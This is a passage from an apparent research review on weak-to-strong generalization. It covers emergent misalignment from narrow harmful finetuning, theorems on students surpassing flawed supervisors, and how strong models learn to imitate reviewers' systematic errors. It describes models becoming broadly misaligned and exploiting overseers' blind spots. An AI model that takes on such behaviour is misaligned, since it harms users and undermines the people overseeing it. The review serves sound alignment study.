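Efficiency here means how low the loss on the medical examples is for a given size of change to the model. The researchers scaled each solution up and down and measured the loss at each size. The general solution reached a lower loss than the narrow one, usually with a smaller change. It kept its advantage even when they scaled the narrow solution to its best size.

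By stability they mean how well a solution survives random disturbance. They replaced the learned weights $x$ with a mixture

$$x' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\;x + \varepsilon\,y$$

where $y$ is noise at right angles to $x$. At $\varepsilon = 0.6$, for example, the mixture keeps 0.8 of the original weights. At every noise level, the narrow solution's loss rose more than the general one's. Turner and Soligo also took models that had learned the narrow solution, removed the penalty and continued training on medical advice alone. The models became broadly misaligned again.

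The general solution, "be harmful", is simpler than the narrow one, "be harmful, but only about medicine". More surprisingly, it also fits the medical examples better, even though those examples contain nothing but medicine. In the discussion of the post, one of the researchers tentatively suggested that this is because the narrow solution has to recognise medical questions and incurs a large loss when it misses one. Suppose the general solution always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 1 bit. A narrow solution might give it 0.6 on 95% of questions and 0.001 on the 5% that it fails to recognise. Its average probability is higher, at 0.57, but its average loss is also higher, at about 1.2 bits.

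A reader objected that models recognise medical questions very well, so such misses should be rare. Another pointed out that GPT-4o had written the bad advice in response to a short request for subtle misalignment, which would make the general solution closer to how the data were made. Neither explanation has been tested properly, and Turner and Soligo say they don't know why pretraining produces such a broad and efficient representation of misalignment.

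Their measures do not all agree, either. The general solution makes a smaller change to the weights, but it moves the model's outputs about twice as far from the original, even on medical questions. Burns and colleagues suggest that a salient concept shouldn't require much change to the model, but applying this requires choosing how to measure that change. The broad concept is more salient if we measure the change in weights, while the narrow one is more salient if we measure the change in outputs.

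The penalty is the most discouraging part for a company training a model on its reviewers' labels. Turner and Soligo could write examples that ruled out the rival concept only because they already knew what it was, and a test on medical questions alone would not have revealed a problem.

Training on advice in a single field can also cause broad misalignment when only a quarter of that advice is harmful, according to a result by Wang and colleagues that Turner and Soligo cite. Weak supervisors are often wrong more than a quarter of the time, but their errors are mostly honest mistakes about yes-or-no questions, which should make a model less likely to act like a harmful assistant.

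Emergent misalignment could also be a hopeful sign. If a few thousand examples from one field can bring out a broad concept of bad behaviour, examples of good behaviour might bring out a broad concept of good behaviour. The experiments can't confirm this because they start from chat models that developers have already trained to behave well.

### How broad the effect is

Work from 2026 supports part of this account and conflicts with the rest. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a solution that fits the training data without causing broad misalignment. They finetuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice, varying how the learning rate rose and fell, which sometimes leads a network to a different solution. Among runs that fit the data equally well, none was meaningfully better aligned than the others. Ordinary training seems to lead reliably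 to the broad concept, at least in this model.

They also finetuned models on answers to chemistry questions from an online forum, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers. Both sets made the models broadly misaligned, though the downvoted answers did so more. The most upvoted answers seem unlikely to convey a harmful persona, so there may be a simpler explanation. Perhaps any narrow finetuning wears away some of a chat model's safety training. If so, part of the misalignment comes from forgetting and isn't evidence about which concept is salient.

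Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea of a general evil persona. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the training prompts in the original model's activations. The further away a prompt was, the less harmful the finetuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. They computed this from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which makes the relationship look stronger than it is for single prompts. When they instead told models to act evil, harmfulness had no consistent relationship with distance.

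The format of the training data also mattered. Rewriting bad advice as code, or insecure code as advice, cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average without changing the content. In one model, the misalignment direction from medical advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77 with the one from financial advice, but −0.04 with the one from insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%.

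*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found the effect brittle. Its models seemed to recover almost immediately when trained on a few good examples, but this was largely due to differences in response length.

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. In reply to earlier criticism, Soligo said that it depends on what counts as "broad", and that she and her colleagues use "domain" to mean a subject. By that standard, going from wrong advice about vitamins to misaligned answers on non-medical questions is a large step, even if both are replies to someone asking for advice. Li and colleagues' results are compatible with this, and suggest that the broad concept prevails over the narrow one near the training data but weakens further away.

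If distance has the same effect on concepts people want to elicit, training on short programs could bring out a model's concept of security for other short programs but barely change how it classifies million-line programs. A company could check this only on programs of intermediate length, where finding the correct labels is expensive but still possible.

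## Theories of how wrong labels can yield right answers

Even for programs much like the ones its reviewers labelled, the company needs a reason to expect that wrong labels will bring out a model's concept of security. Several groups have proved theorems about when a student trained to match its supervisor's labels will outdo the supervisor. All of them assume that the student already has something like a latent concept of the task, but they differ on where it lies, and we can learn little about real models from a theorem whose version of the assumption is false.

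### Mistakes the student cannot represent

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) treats finetuning as choosing a function from a fixed set. The pretrained network turns each input into a list of features, and finetuning only sets the weight on each feature. The theorem covers tasks with numerical answers, such as a risk score for a program. The distance $d$ between two functions is the average squared difference between their outputs.

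The main theorem needs three assumptions. The set has to be convex, meaning that any blend of two functions in the set is also in the set (weighted sums of fixed features always satisfy this). The target, which gives the correct answer for every input, has to be in the set. And the student has to find the function in the set that is closest to the supervisor's answers. It then follows that

$$d(\text{student}, \text{target}) \le d(\text{supervisor}, \text{target}) - d(\text{student}, \text{supervisor})$$

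Charikar and colleagues call the last term the misfit. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the trained student disagrees with the supervisor by 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.18.

The proof treats each function as a point, with the target inside the convex set and the supervisor outside it. The student is the point in the set nearest to the supervisor. Because the set is convex, the straight line from the student to the target stays inside it. If the angle at the student between the target and the supervisor were less than 90°, a point slightly along that line would be closer to the supervisor than the student is, which is impossible. The angle is therefore at least 90°. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from the supervisor to the target is then at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each of them, which is the inequality above.

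The theorem's version of the latent concept is the assumption that the target is in the set, meaning that some weighting of the student's existing features gives the right answer every time. This is a strong form of the representation claim. The theorem doesn't need the salience claim, because it treats every function in the set as equally easy to reach. The student improves on its supervisor only because no function in the set can reproduce all of the supervisor's error. If the set contained the supervisor's function, the student would copy it exactly, and the misfit and the guaranteed gain would both be zero.

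The guarantee can fail badly when the target is outside the set. For example, a program's true risk score might be the sum of two unrelated parts, one for coding flaws and one for weak cryptography, and the student might have no features for cryptography. The supervisor scores the cryptography perfectly but has an error of 0.10 on coding flaws. The student reproduces the supervisor's coding-flaw scores, including that error, and misses the cryptography, which adds 0.20. Its total error is 0.30, three times the supervisor's. The misfit is 0.20, so the formula would put the student's error at no more than −0.10, which is impossible because an error can't be negative.

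A second theorem by Charikar and colleagues covers this case by adding a correction that grows with $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error of the best function in the set. Because of the square root, even a small gap in the student's features can matter. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ is 0.1.

Disagreement with the supervisor can therefore be a sign of improvement or of loss. Charikar and colleagues showed this with small networks trained on artificial data. When an eight-layer network learned from a two-layer one, its gain in accuracy almost exactly equaled the misfit. When they swapped the two networks, the misfit matched the loss in accuracy instead. Strength in this theory has to mean better features rather than more parameters, since the eight-layer network also behaved like the weaker model when it had too little pretraining data to learn good features.

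They also tested the theory on real data, using a model pretrained on molecules to predict their properties. On one dataset, the student's true error exceeded the supervisor's error minus the misfit by 0.04 to 0.17 for all eight supervisors. The correction was therefore not negligible, though the supervisor with the smallest error minus misfit did produce the best student. An overseer could measure the misfit without correct labels, but calculating the bound also requires the supervisor's error, which an overseer of a superhuman model wouldn't know.

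The original language experiments used yes-or-no labels rather than numerical ones. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to a family of error measures that includes cross-entropy, the usual one for classification. It also weakens the convexity requirement, which generally fails when finetuning changes the whole network. The student is instead a blend of $k$ strong models, and the bound has an extra error term that shrinks as $k$ grows.

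### Mistakes surrounded by correct labels

A student may be able to represent a mistake and still not learn it, because learning it would cause errors elsewhere. Suppose the reviewers flag nine programs for the same SQL injection flaw and pass a tenth by oversight. If the student treats all ten programs alike, flagging them all contradicts one label, while passing them all contradicts nine, so it will flag them all and correct the oversight.

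*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) turned this idea into a theorem. Each case has a neighbourhood of similar cases, such as the fluent paraphrases of a text. The theorem requires the student to be robust, meaning it usually gives neighbours the same answer, and the data to satisfy a condition called expansion, with a strength $c$. Roughly, if a group contains half of the correctly labelled cases, its neighbours must include more than a fraction $c/2$ of the wrongly labelled ones.

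In the simplest version, the student gives every case the same answer as all its neighbours. If the supervisor mislabels a share $\alpha$ of the cases, and the student doesn't disagree with the labels too often, then

$$\text{err}(\text{student}, \text{truth}) \le \text{err}(\text{student}, \text{labels}) + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right)$$

With $c = 0$ the bound is trivial, since the student's error rate can't exceed the rate at which it disagrees with the labels plus the labels' own error rate. Once $c$ exceeds 2/3, the second term is negative. For example, if the supervisor is wrong on 20% of cases, $c$ is 0.8 and the student disagrees with 16% of the labels, the student's error rate is at most 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12, or 12%.

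Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews with a crude supervisor. It labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appeared more often, and otherwise gave no label. A student that only counts words can copy this rule perfectly by giving those two words large weights and ignoring the rest, but it then repeats every mistake and learns nothing about the unlabelled reviews. The experiment instead used a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that represents the meaning of sentences. This student couldn't fit the rule exactly.

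| Reviews | Measured $c$ | Supervisor's error | Bound on student's error | Student's error, labelled reviews | Student's error, unlabelled reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% | 29% |

(The student's errors are the worst of five training runs, and the bound applies to labelled reviews and comes from a tighter version of the formula.) As the theory predicted, the student corrected most of the supervisor's mistakes on negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive ones. It also did much better than guessing on reviews the supervisor hadn't labelled. A second theorem explains this result under the assumption that unlabelled cases have enough labelled neighbours.

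In this theory, the latent concept lies in which cases the student treats as alike. A student with a concept of security would treat two programs with the same flaw as neighbours, even if they looked different. The theory allows any definition of a neighbourhood, but the guarantee is useful only if the student's answers are consistent across neighbourhoods that contain both wrong and right labels.

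The theory therefore works well for oversights but poorly for systematic blind spots. If the reviewers approve every program that uses a certain encryption library, the wrongly labelled programs are mostly neighbours of each other, and the student can easily learn the mistake. The longest programs may have no labelled neighbours. A company could measure expansion on a sample of its data, but Lang and colleagues' procedure needs the correct label for every case in the sample.

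*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) builds on this work by attributing expansion to overlap examples, which are training examples that contain both a pattern the supervisor can use and a harder one that only the student can learn. For example, a program might have an obvious injection flaw and a subtle error in how it handles memory. The reviewers label it insecure because of the obvious flaw, and the student can learn from the same label that the subtle error is also a sign of insecure code. This would help with subtle errors only if they often appear alongside obvious ones.

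### Alignment as a choice among concepts

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, treat a strong model as a mixture of latent concepts, each with a prior probability of producing the answer. Aligning the model means moving all the probability to one desired concept, which the supervisor already uses to answer, but badly.

The researchers' main example is teaching a model to talk like a pirate. When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, Falcon 7B, a small model, answered in a pirate's voice that it was John Wayne. They wanted the style, but the answer was wrong, because Paul Newman played the role. A good student model would learn the style and keep its own knowledge of films.

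Somerstep and colleagues prove that plain finetuning can't do this in their model if the supervisor's errors are biased. They describe finetuning as a compromise between fitting the weak labels and staying close to the original strong model. Let $A$ be the supervisor's squared bias, $B$ the original model's squared bias, and $w$ the weight that finetuning gives to the labels. Leaving out a further term that is never negative, the result is

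$$\text{expected error} \ge w^2 A + (1-w)^2 B$$

If $A$ is 0.4 and $B$ is 0.8, an equal compromise has an error of at least 0.3. The best weighting, with two thirds on the labels, still leaves an error of about 0.27. More labels don't reduce this error, because both the labels and the original model are biased. But if the supervisor's errors are only random noise, a student that fits the labels without any pull towards the original model is right on average, though it needs more labels than if they were all correct.

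This is compatible with Charikar and colleagues' proof that the same kind of training helps, because the two theories give the student different sets of functions. In Somerstep and colleagues' analysis of plain finetuning, the student can choose any linear function, including the supervisor's biased one, so nothing prevents it from copying the bias. They also show that restricting the student to blends of its existing concepts, which finetuning doesn't do by itself, would remove much of the error in the labels.

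Their alternative, label refinement, tries to impose it indirectly. Researchers put some weakly labelled examples in the strong model's prompt, have the model write new answers to the remaining questions, and finetune it on those. When GPT-3.5 answered the Billy the Kid question this way, it kept the pirate voice and named Paul Newman. In the theory, the model infers the concept from the examples and then answers from its own knowledge. The error from choosing the wrong concept is at most proportional to

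$$\sum_{k \ne k^*} \frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_{k^*}}\, e^{-n\rho}$$

where $k^*$ is the intended concept, $\alpha_k$ is the prior probability of concept $k$, $n$ is the number of examples in the prompt, and $\rho$ is larger when the supervisor is better.

The ratio $\alpha_k/\alpha_{k^*}$ is a mathematical version of salience. If a single rival is 1,000 times as probable as the intended concept and $\rho$ is 0.1, this term falls below 1 after about 69 examples and reaches 0.01 after about 115. Each extra example shrinks the term by the same factor, so low salience is only a modest obstacle.

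That optimistic result assumes that the supervisor's mistakes may weaken the evidence for the intended concept but don't provide evidence for a rival. In the mathematics, each concept is a direction, and the supervisor's direction must be at right angles to every concept except the intended one. Reviewers' mistakes, however, are direct evidence for the concept "what the reviewers would say". If the strong model has that concept, the assumption is false, and more examples in the prompt would make the wrong concept more probable.

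In the experiments, an AI judge scored answers out of 10 for content and style. On TruthfulQA questions, GPT-4o mini with labels from Llama 2 7B scored 7.3 for content and 8.0 for style after refinement. Training through an intermediate model gave 3.8 and 8.4. A stand-in for Burns and colleagues' confidence method, which mixed the model's own answers into the training data, gave 7.9 and 2.4. On maths problems, plain finetuning often made GPT-3.5 substantially worse. Refinement improved it, but helped GPT-4o mini much less.

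Somerstep and colleagues argue that weak-to-strong generalization has occurred only if the student also beats the original strong model. This is a sensible standard for elicitation, since a student can beat a poor supervisor while losing some of its own ability. The 2023 chess students that got worse with finetuning don't meet this standard, but Goel and colleagues' large models do on average.

*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, shows that labels refined by their method come from a mixture of the concepts the model infers. If the model recognises the intended concept from its prompt 90% of the time, one refined answer in ten comes from another concept, however many questions the model answers. Longer prompts reduce this share, but it generally doesn't reach zero at any fixed prompt length.

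The paper's idealised alternative provably avoids this error. It first identifies the concepts and matches the strong model's to the supervisor's. It then takes the proportions from the supervisor and the content from the strong model. In a small test, the researchers sorted GPT-4o mini's answers into clusters by persona, found the cluster most like the weak answers, and finetuned the model on that cluster. The model learned the persona without losing accuracy.

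The matching step requires the supervisor's version of each concept to be closer to the strong model's version of that concept than to any of the model's other concepts. Personas are an easy case because a pirate's answers are very different from an ordinary assistant's. When the task is to judge whether code is secure, the reviewers' labels may be closer to the model's concept of what reviewers say than to its concept of security, and the procedure would then choose the wrong concept with high confidence.

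### Finding a direction in a known subspace

The theories so far explain little about how training reaches a concept step by step. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) analyse the training of a reward model with two layers of neurons. The true reward is a sum of parts, one for each task, and each part depends on a single direction in the input space. Pretraining has given the strong model a smaller subspace that contains the direction for the task it has to learn, but not the direction itself.

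A model can represent the subspace that contains the right direction without identifying the direction itself. In the numerical experiment, inputs had 1,024 dimensions and the subspace had 128. A random direction in 128 dimensions typically has an alignment of about 0.09 with the right one, where 1 is perfect. After training, neurons that started above that level and met certain other conditions reached about 0.95.

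They prove that the number of training steps needed grows roughly as $s^{3/2}$, where $s$ is the dimension of the subspace, and does not depend on the size of the whole input space. This claim about the student's representation is weaker than Charikar and colleagues' assumption. The representation only narrows down where the solution lies, and the student learns the rest from the labels. This fits Burns and colleagues' finding that training on weak labels made correct answers easier to read with a linear probe.

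However, the theorem doesn't show that the student corrects its supervisor. It assumes that the supervisor's neurons already point almost exactly in the right direction, and the supervisor's remaining error limits how low an error the theorem can guarantee for the student. The student is better in a different sense, because it learns the task while retaining knowledge of other tasks that the small supervisor never had. If the reviewers' labels pointed slightly towards "looks professional" instead of security, the theorem would give no reason to expect the student to correct that error.

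Awano and Suzuki also prove that ordinary finetuning on correct labels can destroy the features for related tasks. Their weakly supervised student draws nearly all its inputs from the relevant subspace and learns from transformed labels, while the student finetuned on correct labels gets inputs from the whole space, so the comparison doesn't show that weak labels are better than correct ones. The results are for artificial data and very simple networks, and Awano and Suzuki note that they haven't analysed how the student's second layer learns.

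### Why a strong enough student might imitate

In these theories, a student corrects its supervisor because something prevents it from learning the supervisor's mistakes. Either it can't represent the mistakes, fitting them would add too much error on similar cases, or they are unrelated to any of its concepts. A sufficiently strong student may not have these limits. It could learn exactly which programs the reviewers get wrong, including exceptions for particular libraries and authors, without changing its answers on other programs.

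A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis a prior probability and multiplies it by the probability that the hypothesis assigned to each label. As in the earlier compression example, an accurate simulation of the reviewers predicts the labels better than the security concept does, so with enough labels the simulation becomes more probable, however small its prior.

As an invented example, suppose the reviewers mislabel a share $e$ of programs and the student considers two hypotheses. The first is the security concept plus random noise, which gives probability $1-e$ to the label the concept predicts and $e$ to the other. The second is a perfect simulator of the reviewers, which gives probability 1 to every label they assign. The simulator gains an average of $H(e)$ bits per label, the same quantity that corrections require in the compression example, and each bit doubles the odds in its favour.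 If the security concept starts with an advantage of $A$ bits, it has about $A - nH(e)$ left after $n$ labels.

At $e = 0.1$, the simulator gains 0.469 bits per label. With an advantage of 1,000 bits, the student initially assigns the security concept $2^{1000}$ times the simulator's probability. That advantage is gone after about 1,000/0.469, or 2,130, labels. The change is abrupt. A hundred labels earlier, the odds still favour the security concept by more than 100 trillion to one, and a hundred labels later they favour the simulator by about as much.

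Random mistakes give a different result. If the reviewers mislabelled one program in ten by rolling a ten-sided die, their mistakes could be reproduced only by listing them. The list would take about 0.469 bits per label, which cancels the gain, and it wouldn't help to predict any new label. No short simulator of the reviewers exists in this case, so the security concept keeps its advantage however many labels the company collects.

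Real supervisors are somewhere between these cases. Lang and colleagues point out that when the supervisor is a model, its mistakes aren't random in this sense, because the same input always gets the same wrong label. But a fixed mistake can still be hard to predict. A supervisor with half a billion 16-bit parameters takes 8 billion bits to store. If it were wrong 10% of the time, a student that had to learn all those bits would need about 17 billion labels before simulating the supervisor became the better explanation of them. A student that already shared much of the supervisor's knowledge would need far fewer. People's mistakes may be especially easy for a language model to predict, since it was pretrained to predict what people write.

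The student can also go wrong long before it could simulate its supervisor perfectly. Suppose that half of the reviewers' mistakes come from approving faulty programs that use the encryption library, and the other half are random. Adding the exception "always approve programs that use this library" to the security concept lowers its error rate on the labels from 10% to 5%, which shortens the encoding of each label by about 0.18 bits on average. If the exception takes 30 bits to specify, a Bayesian student would favor the concept with the exception after about 160 labels. Such a student would therefore copy simple, systematic mistakes first.

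The argument doesn't prove that every stronger model will imitate its supervisor. An adult who is good at arithmetic may still be unable to predict which sums a particular child will get wrong. A student can simulate its supervisor accurately only if it is much stronger than the supervisor or has a lot of information about it. In the 2023 results, larger students recovered less of the gap on chess but more of it on language tasks, which fits no simple rule about how a student's strength affects imitation.

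### Limiting the influence of the labels

One possible response is for a Bayesian learner to treat weak labels as weaker evidence, giving each a weight below 1 so that it shifts the odds by less than an ordinary observation would. A constant weight only delays the problem. If every label counted for a tenth as much, the learner would come to favor the simulator after 21,300 labels instead of 2,130.

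Preventing imitation altogether requires limiting the labels' total weight. For example, if each label counts for 0.1% less than the one before, the total never exceeds that of 1,000 ordinary labels. The simulator can then gain at most 469 bits, so the security concept keeps at least 531 bits of its original advantage. The limit also makes intuitive sense, because the millionth opinion from the same reviewers probably adds little information about security beyond the first few thousand.

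The limit on the number of labels is hard to choose. It has to be low enough to preserve the security concept's advantage over the simulator, and nobody knows how to measure that advantage in a real model. But a low limit can also leave a bad hypothesis ahead of the security concept. Suppose "uses a well-known library" starts 600 bits ahead and fits the labels worse by half a bit per label. With a limit of 1,000 labels, the security concept would gain only 500 bits and stay behind. Limiting the labels also adds nothing to what the student knows, so it can't help with programs for which the student has no good concept of security.

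Neural networks don't carry out these calculations, and gradient training is only roughly Bayesian. A Bayesian learner keeps track of every hypothesis at once, while training adjusts one set of weights in small steps. A simulator could be a probable hypothesis but hard for training to reach, if none of the small steps towards it improved the fit. Or the student might learn its supervisor's habits one at a time, starting with the library. Training also often uses the same labels several times, which a Bayesian would consider double-counting the evidence. The figure of 2,130 labels therefore can't be used to predict when a real student would begin to imitate.

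Some ordinary training choices resemble a limit on evidence. A lower learning rate makes each label count for less, and stopping early limits the labels' total influence. Awano and Suzuki offer their result on preserving other features as a theoretical justification for early stopping. Early stopping helped in Burns and colleagues' reward-modelling experiments, but they used correct labels to decide when to stop. The best time to stop depends on how quickly a student learns its supervisor's mistakes compared with the task, and none of these theories predicts that for a real language model.

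## Imitation of the weak supervisor's errors

Theory can't yet predict when a real student will start to learn its supervisor's mistakes, but researchers who have the correct labels can watch for it. A clear sign is that the student's accuracy falls while its agreement with the weak labels rises.

### Accuracy during training

Burns and colleagues looked for imitation of supervisors' errors in 2023 by scoring students against the correct labels during training. On reward modelling, students close in size to their supervisors typically kept improving. Much larger students often improved at first, then began to get worse well before the end of the first epoch (one pass through the training data).

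The students' accuracy apparently declined within the first epoch because they were learning patterns in the supervisor's mistakes that carried over from one example to the next. Networks also often lose accuracy when they see the same examples many times and memorise them, but that can't explain this decline, because every example is still new in the first epoch.

To estimate the cost, Burns and colleagues used the correct labels to find each student's best moment in training. On reward modelling, stopping then improved PGR by about 5 percentage points. On language tasks, it gave a PGR 15 points higher than at the end of training, and 10 points higher than if they stopped when the student best matched a held-out set of weak labels. The 10-point figure is the relevant one for superhuman models, whose overseers would have only weak labels to test against. (The gains may be slightly overstated,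 because the best of many noisy scores is partly luck.)

### Agreement with the supervisor

Another measure of imitation is agreement, the share of test questions on which student and supervisor give the same answer. A perfect student would agree with its supervisor only when the supervisor was right, so agreement would equal the supervisor's accuracy. With plain finetuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than that, on all three kinds of task and for students of every size.

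On yes-or-no questions, two models that are both wrong have given the same answer. If the supervisor's accuracy is $a$, the student's is $s$ and their agreement is $A$, the share of questions that both get wrong is

$$\frac{1 + A - a - s}{2}$$

Suppose the supervisor is right 70% of the time, the student is right 76% of the time, and they agree on 82% of questions. Then, for every 100 questions, the student repeats 18 of the supervisor's 30 mistakes and adds 6 of its own.

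Some of those 18 may not be copies, because both models can independently get a hard question wrong. Goel and colleagues provide a cleaner estimate. On questions that the strong ceiling got right, their student models repeated about 28% of the supervisors' mistakes.

Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less with their supervisors than smaller students did, especially on questions the supervisors got wrong. They had expected larger students to imitate better, since a larger network can fit more complicated patterns. They suggest that a pretrained model may have difficulty fitting a smaller model's errors from limited finetuning data. Two earlier studies of distillation, in which one network trains on another's outputs, had found a similar difficulty.

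The students with the largest advantage over their supervisors copied fewer mistakes but also lost accuracy late in training. This can happen if those students reach a much higher peak and then lose only part of the gain. Lower agreement with the supervisor isn't always an improvement. On chess, both agreement and PGR fell as students grew. A chess position has many wrong moves, so a student can stop copying its supervisor's blunder and make a different one.

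### Equally accurate labels with different mistakes

If students copy few of a small model's mistakes because those mistakes are hard to predict, they should copy more when the mistakes follow a simple rule. To test this, Burns and colleagues started from correct labels and flipped enough of them to match the real supervisor's error rate. In one set they flipped labels at random. In others they flipped labels on the longest questions, the shortest questions, those where the strong ceiling model was least confident, or those where it was most confidently correct.

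Students' performance gap recovered (PGR) varied widely between these sets of labels, although all the sets were equally accurate. Students trained on a real supervisor's labels often generalized well for a while and then began to learn the mistakes. Students learned the mistakes much faster when the longest questions had the wrong labels, and often kept improving throughout training when the mistakes were random.

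In a second experiment, Burns and colleagues made it possible for the student to imitate its supervisor perfectly. They took the internal activations of a mid-sized model as it read simple science questions. Each supervisor was a linear probe that could use only the first $k$ numbers in the activations, while the student was a probe that could use all of them. The student could therefore reproduce any supervisor exactly by ignoring the rest. It trained on 13,000 labels and barely improved on its supervisor. When the researchers replaced the supervisor's mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

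The researchers then combined the two kinds of mistake by adding random errors to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 numbers. The student removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones, and ended up about as accurate as the supervisor had been without the added errors.

If a company trains a strong student on its reviewers' labels for programs, paying three reviewers to check each program would remove many careless slips, but the student may correct most of those anyway. If all three reviewers trust the same faulty encryption library, their majority vote will still mislabel programs that use it, and that is the mistake the student is most likely to learn.

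### The confidence loss

Burns and colleagues wanted the student to learn what the supervisor was trying to do without learning its mistakes. Their most successful method on language tasks changes the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), \hat{f}_t(x)\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the probability the student gives to "yes" on question $x$, and $f_w(x)$ is the supervisor's probability. CE is cross-entropy, which penalises a prediction $p$ for differing from a target $q$:

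$$\mathrm{CE}(p,q) = -q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss on weak labels. In the second, $\hat{f}_t(x)$ is the student's own answer converted to a hard label, which is 1 if $f(x)$ is above a threshold $t$ and 0 otherwise. This term rewards the student for becoming more confident in that answer. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

Minimizing the combined loss is equivalent to training on a blended target, $(1-\alpha)f_w(x) + \alpha\hat{f}_t(x)$. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8, which is above the threshold, so the student's thresholded prediction is 1. Plain finetuning would pull the student down towards 0.3. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student keeps its answer and becomes slightly more confident.

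$\alpha$ started at 0 and rose steadily over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The increase was presumably gradual so that the student could identify the task from the weak labels before it began to reinforce its own answers.

This method raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap between supervisor and student. It reduced the student's agreement with the supervisor mainly on questions the supervisor got wrong. In a few of the most successful cases, the student agreed with the correct answers more often than with the weak labels it had trained on. The student also lost less accuracy late in training. For large gaps, stopping training at the best point, rather than at a point chosen using weak labels, had improved PGR by 15 points without the method but improved it by only about 5 with it.

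Burns and colleagues tried several other ways of discouraging imitation, but none gave a significant improvement. They used stronger weight decay and dropout, two standard methods against overfitting, restricted how finetuning could change the model, added random noise to the weak labels, and used a loss designed for noisy labels. They note that such methods might matter more for student models that are good at imitating their supervisors, which theirs were not.

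### What the confidence loss assumes

Burns and colleagues set the threshold $t$ separately for each training batch so that exactly half of the student's answers counted as "yes". Without such a rule, a student could become very confident by giving the same answer to every question. The rule relies on the assumption that half the correct answers are "yes", which was approximately true because the researchers had balanced their datasets.

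The assumption would be badly wrong for rare problems. If one program in a thousand has a backdoor, a batch of 32 programs will usually contain none, but the rule would treat half of them as having one. Burns and colleagues say that for unbalanced data, this share should be based on the supervisor's predictions. That would help only as far as the supervisor knows how common backdoors are, and reviewers who miss most backdoors would set the share too low.

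In most of their experiments, the balancing rule had little or no effect on generalization, though it helped significantly in a few. The rule therefore doesn't account for most of the gain on balanced data. However, they report poor results with confidence losses when the data were highly unbalanced. The rule is practical only when there are few possible answers, which excludes tasks such as writing code.

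The confidence loss did slightly worse than plain finetuning for smaller students. It also had little effect, or reduced performance, when supervisor and student were close in size, and on datasets where larger models did worse even with correct labels. More fundamentally, it reinforces whichever answer the student already rates as most likely, right or wrong. If the student's answers already tend to follow a concept other than the intended one, the loss will make it more confident in those answers.

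Burns and colleagues tested the loss in a setting where the student could match the weak labels by repeating a word from the prompt. After every question, they added a sentence with the supervisor's label for the answer, correct or incorrect, and asked for the student's own.

| Training method | Average PGR, original tasks | Average PGR, supervisor's answer in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain finetuning | about 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
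| With the confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but its average effect was indistinguishable from zero. The students had the same knowledge as before and trained on the same labels, but the rival concept, "what the supervisor would say", was now easier to use. A good latent concept evidently doesn't protect against imitation when the rival is much easier to apply.

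This is an extreme case, because a real supervisor's opinion usually isn't in the prompt. A student would have to predict it from the question. But a student that could predict it easily and almost perfectly would be in much the same position as one given the opinion in the prompt.

### Why human supervisors may be easier to imitate

Burns and colleagues worry that future models will easily imitate the errors of their human supervisors, a problem they call imitation saliency. Pretraining gives a language model much practice at predicting people, but the student models in their experiments had no comparable practice at predicting the small language models that supervised them. Copying may therefore be a milder problem in these experiments than it will be when people supervise superhuman models, and the figures for performance gap recovered (PGR) may be too optimistic.

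The encouraging trend with size could reverse when the supervisors are human. Larger students were worse at copying small models, but larger language models are generally better at predicting human text, so they may also be better at copying human reviewers' mistakes. To check this, Burns and colleagues suggested having schoolchildren of about eight or nine supervise strong models, to see whether the results resemble those with small models.

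Some evidence suggests that language models can learn to predict human mistakes. Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, developed a method for simulating students who get school questions wrong. It generates examples that link wrong answers to misconceptions, then trains models on them. The models got better at inferring a misconception from a wrong answer, and at predicting the wrong answers a given misconception would produce.

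A student would need both abilities to imitate a human supervisor on new cases. It would have to infer from the labels what the reviewers wrongly believe about, say, an encryption library, then apply that belief to programs the reviewers haven't seen. But Ross and Andreas trained their models specifically to do this, so their results don't show that a model would learn it incidentally from weak labels.

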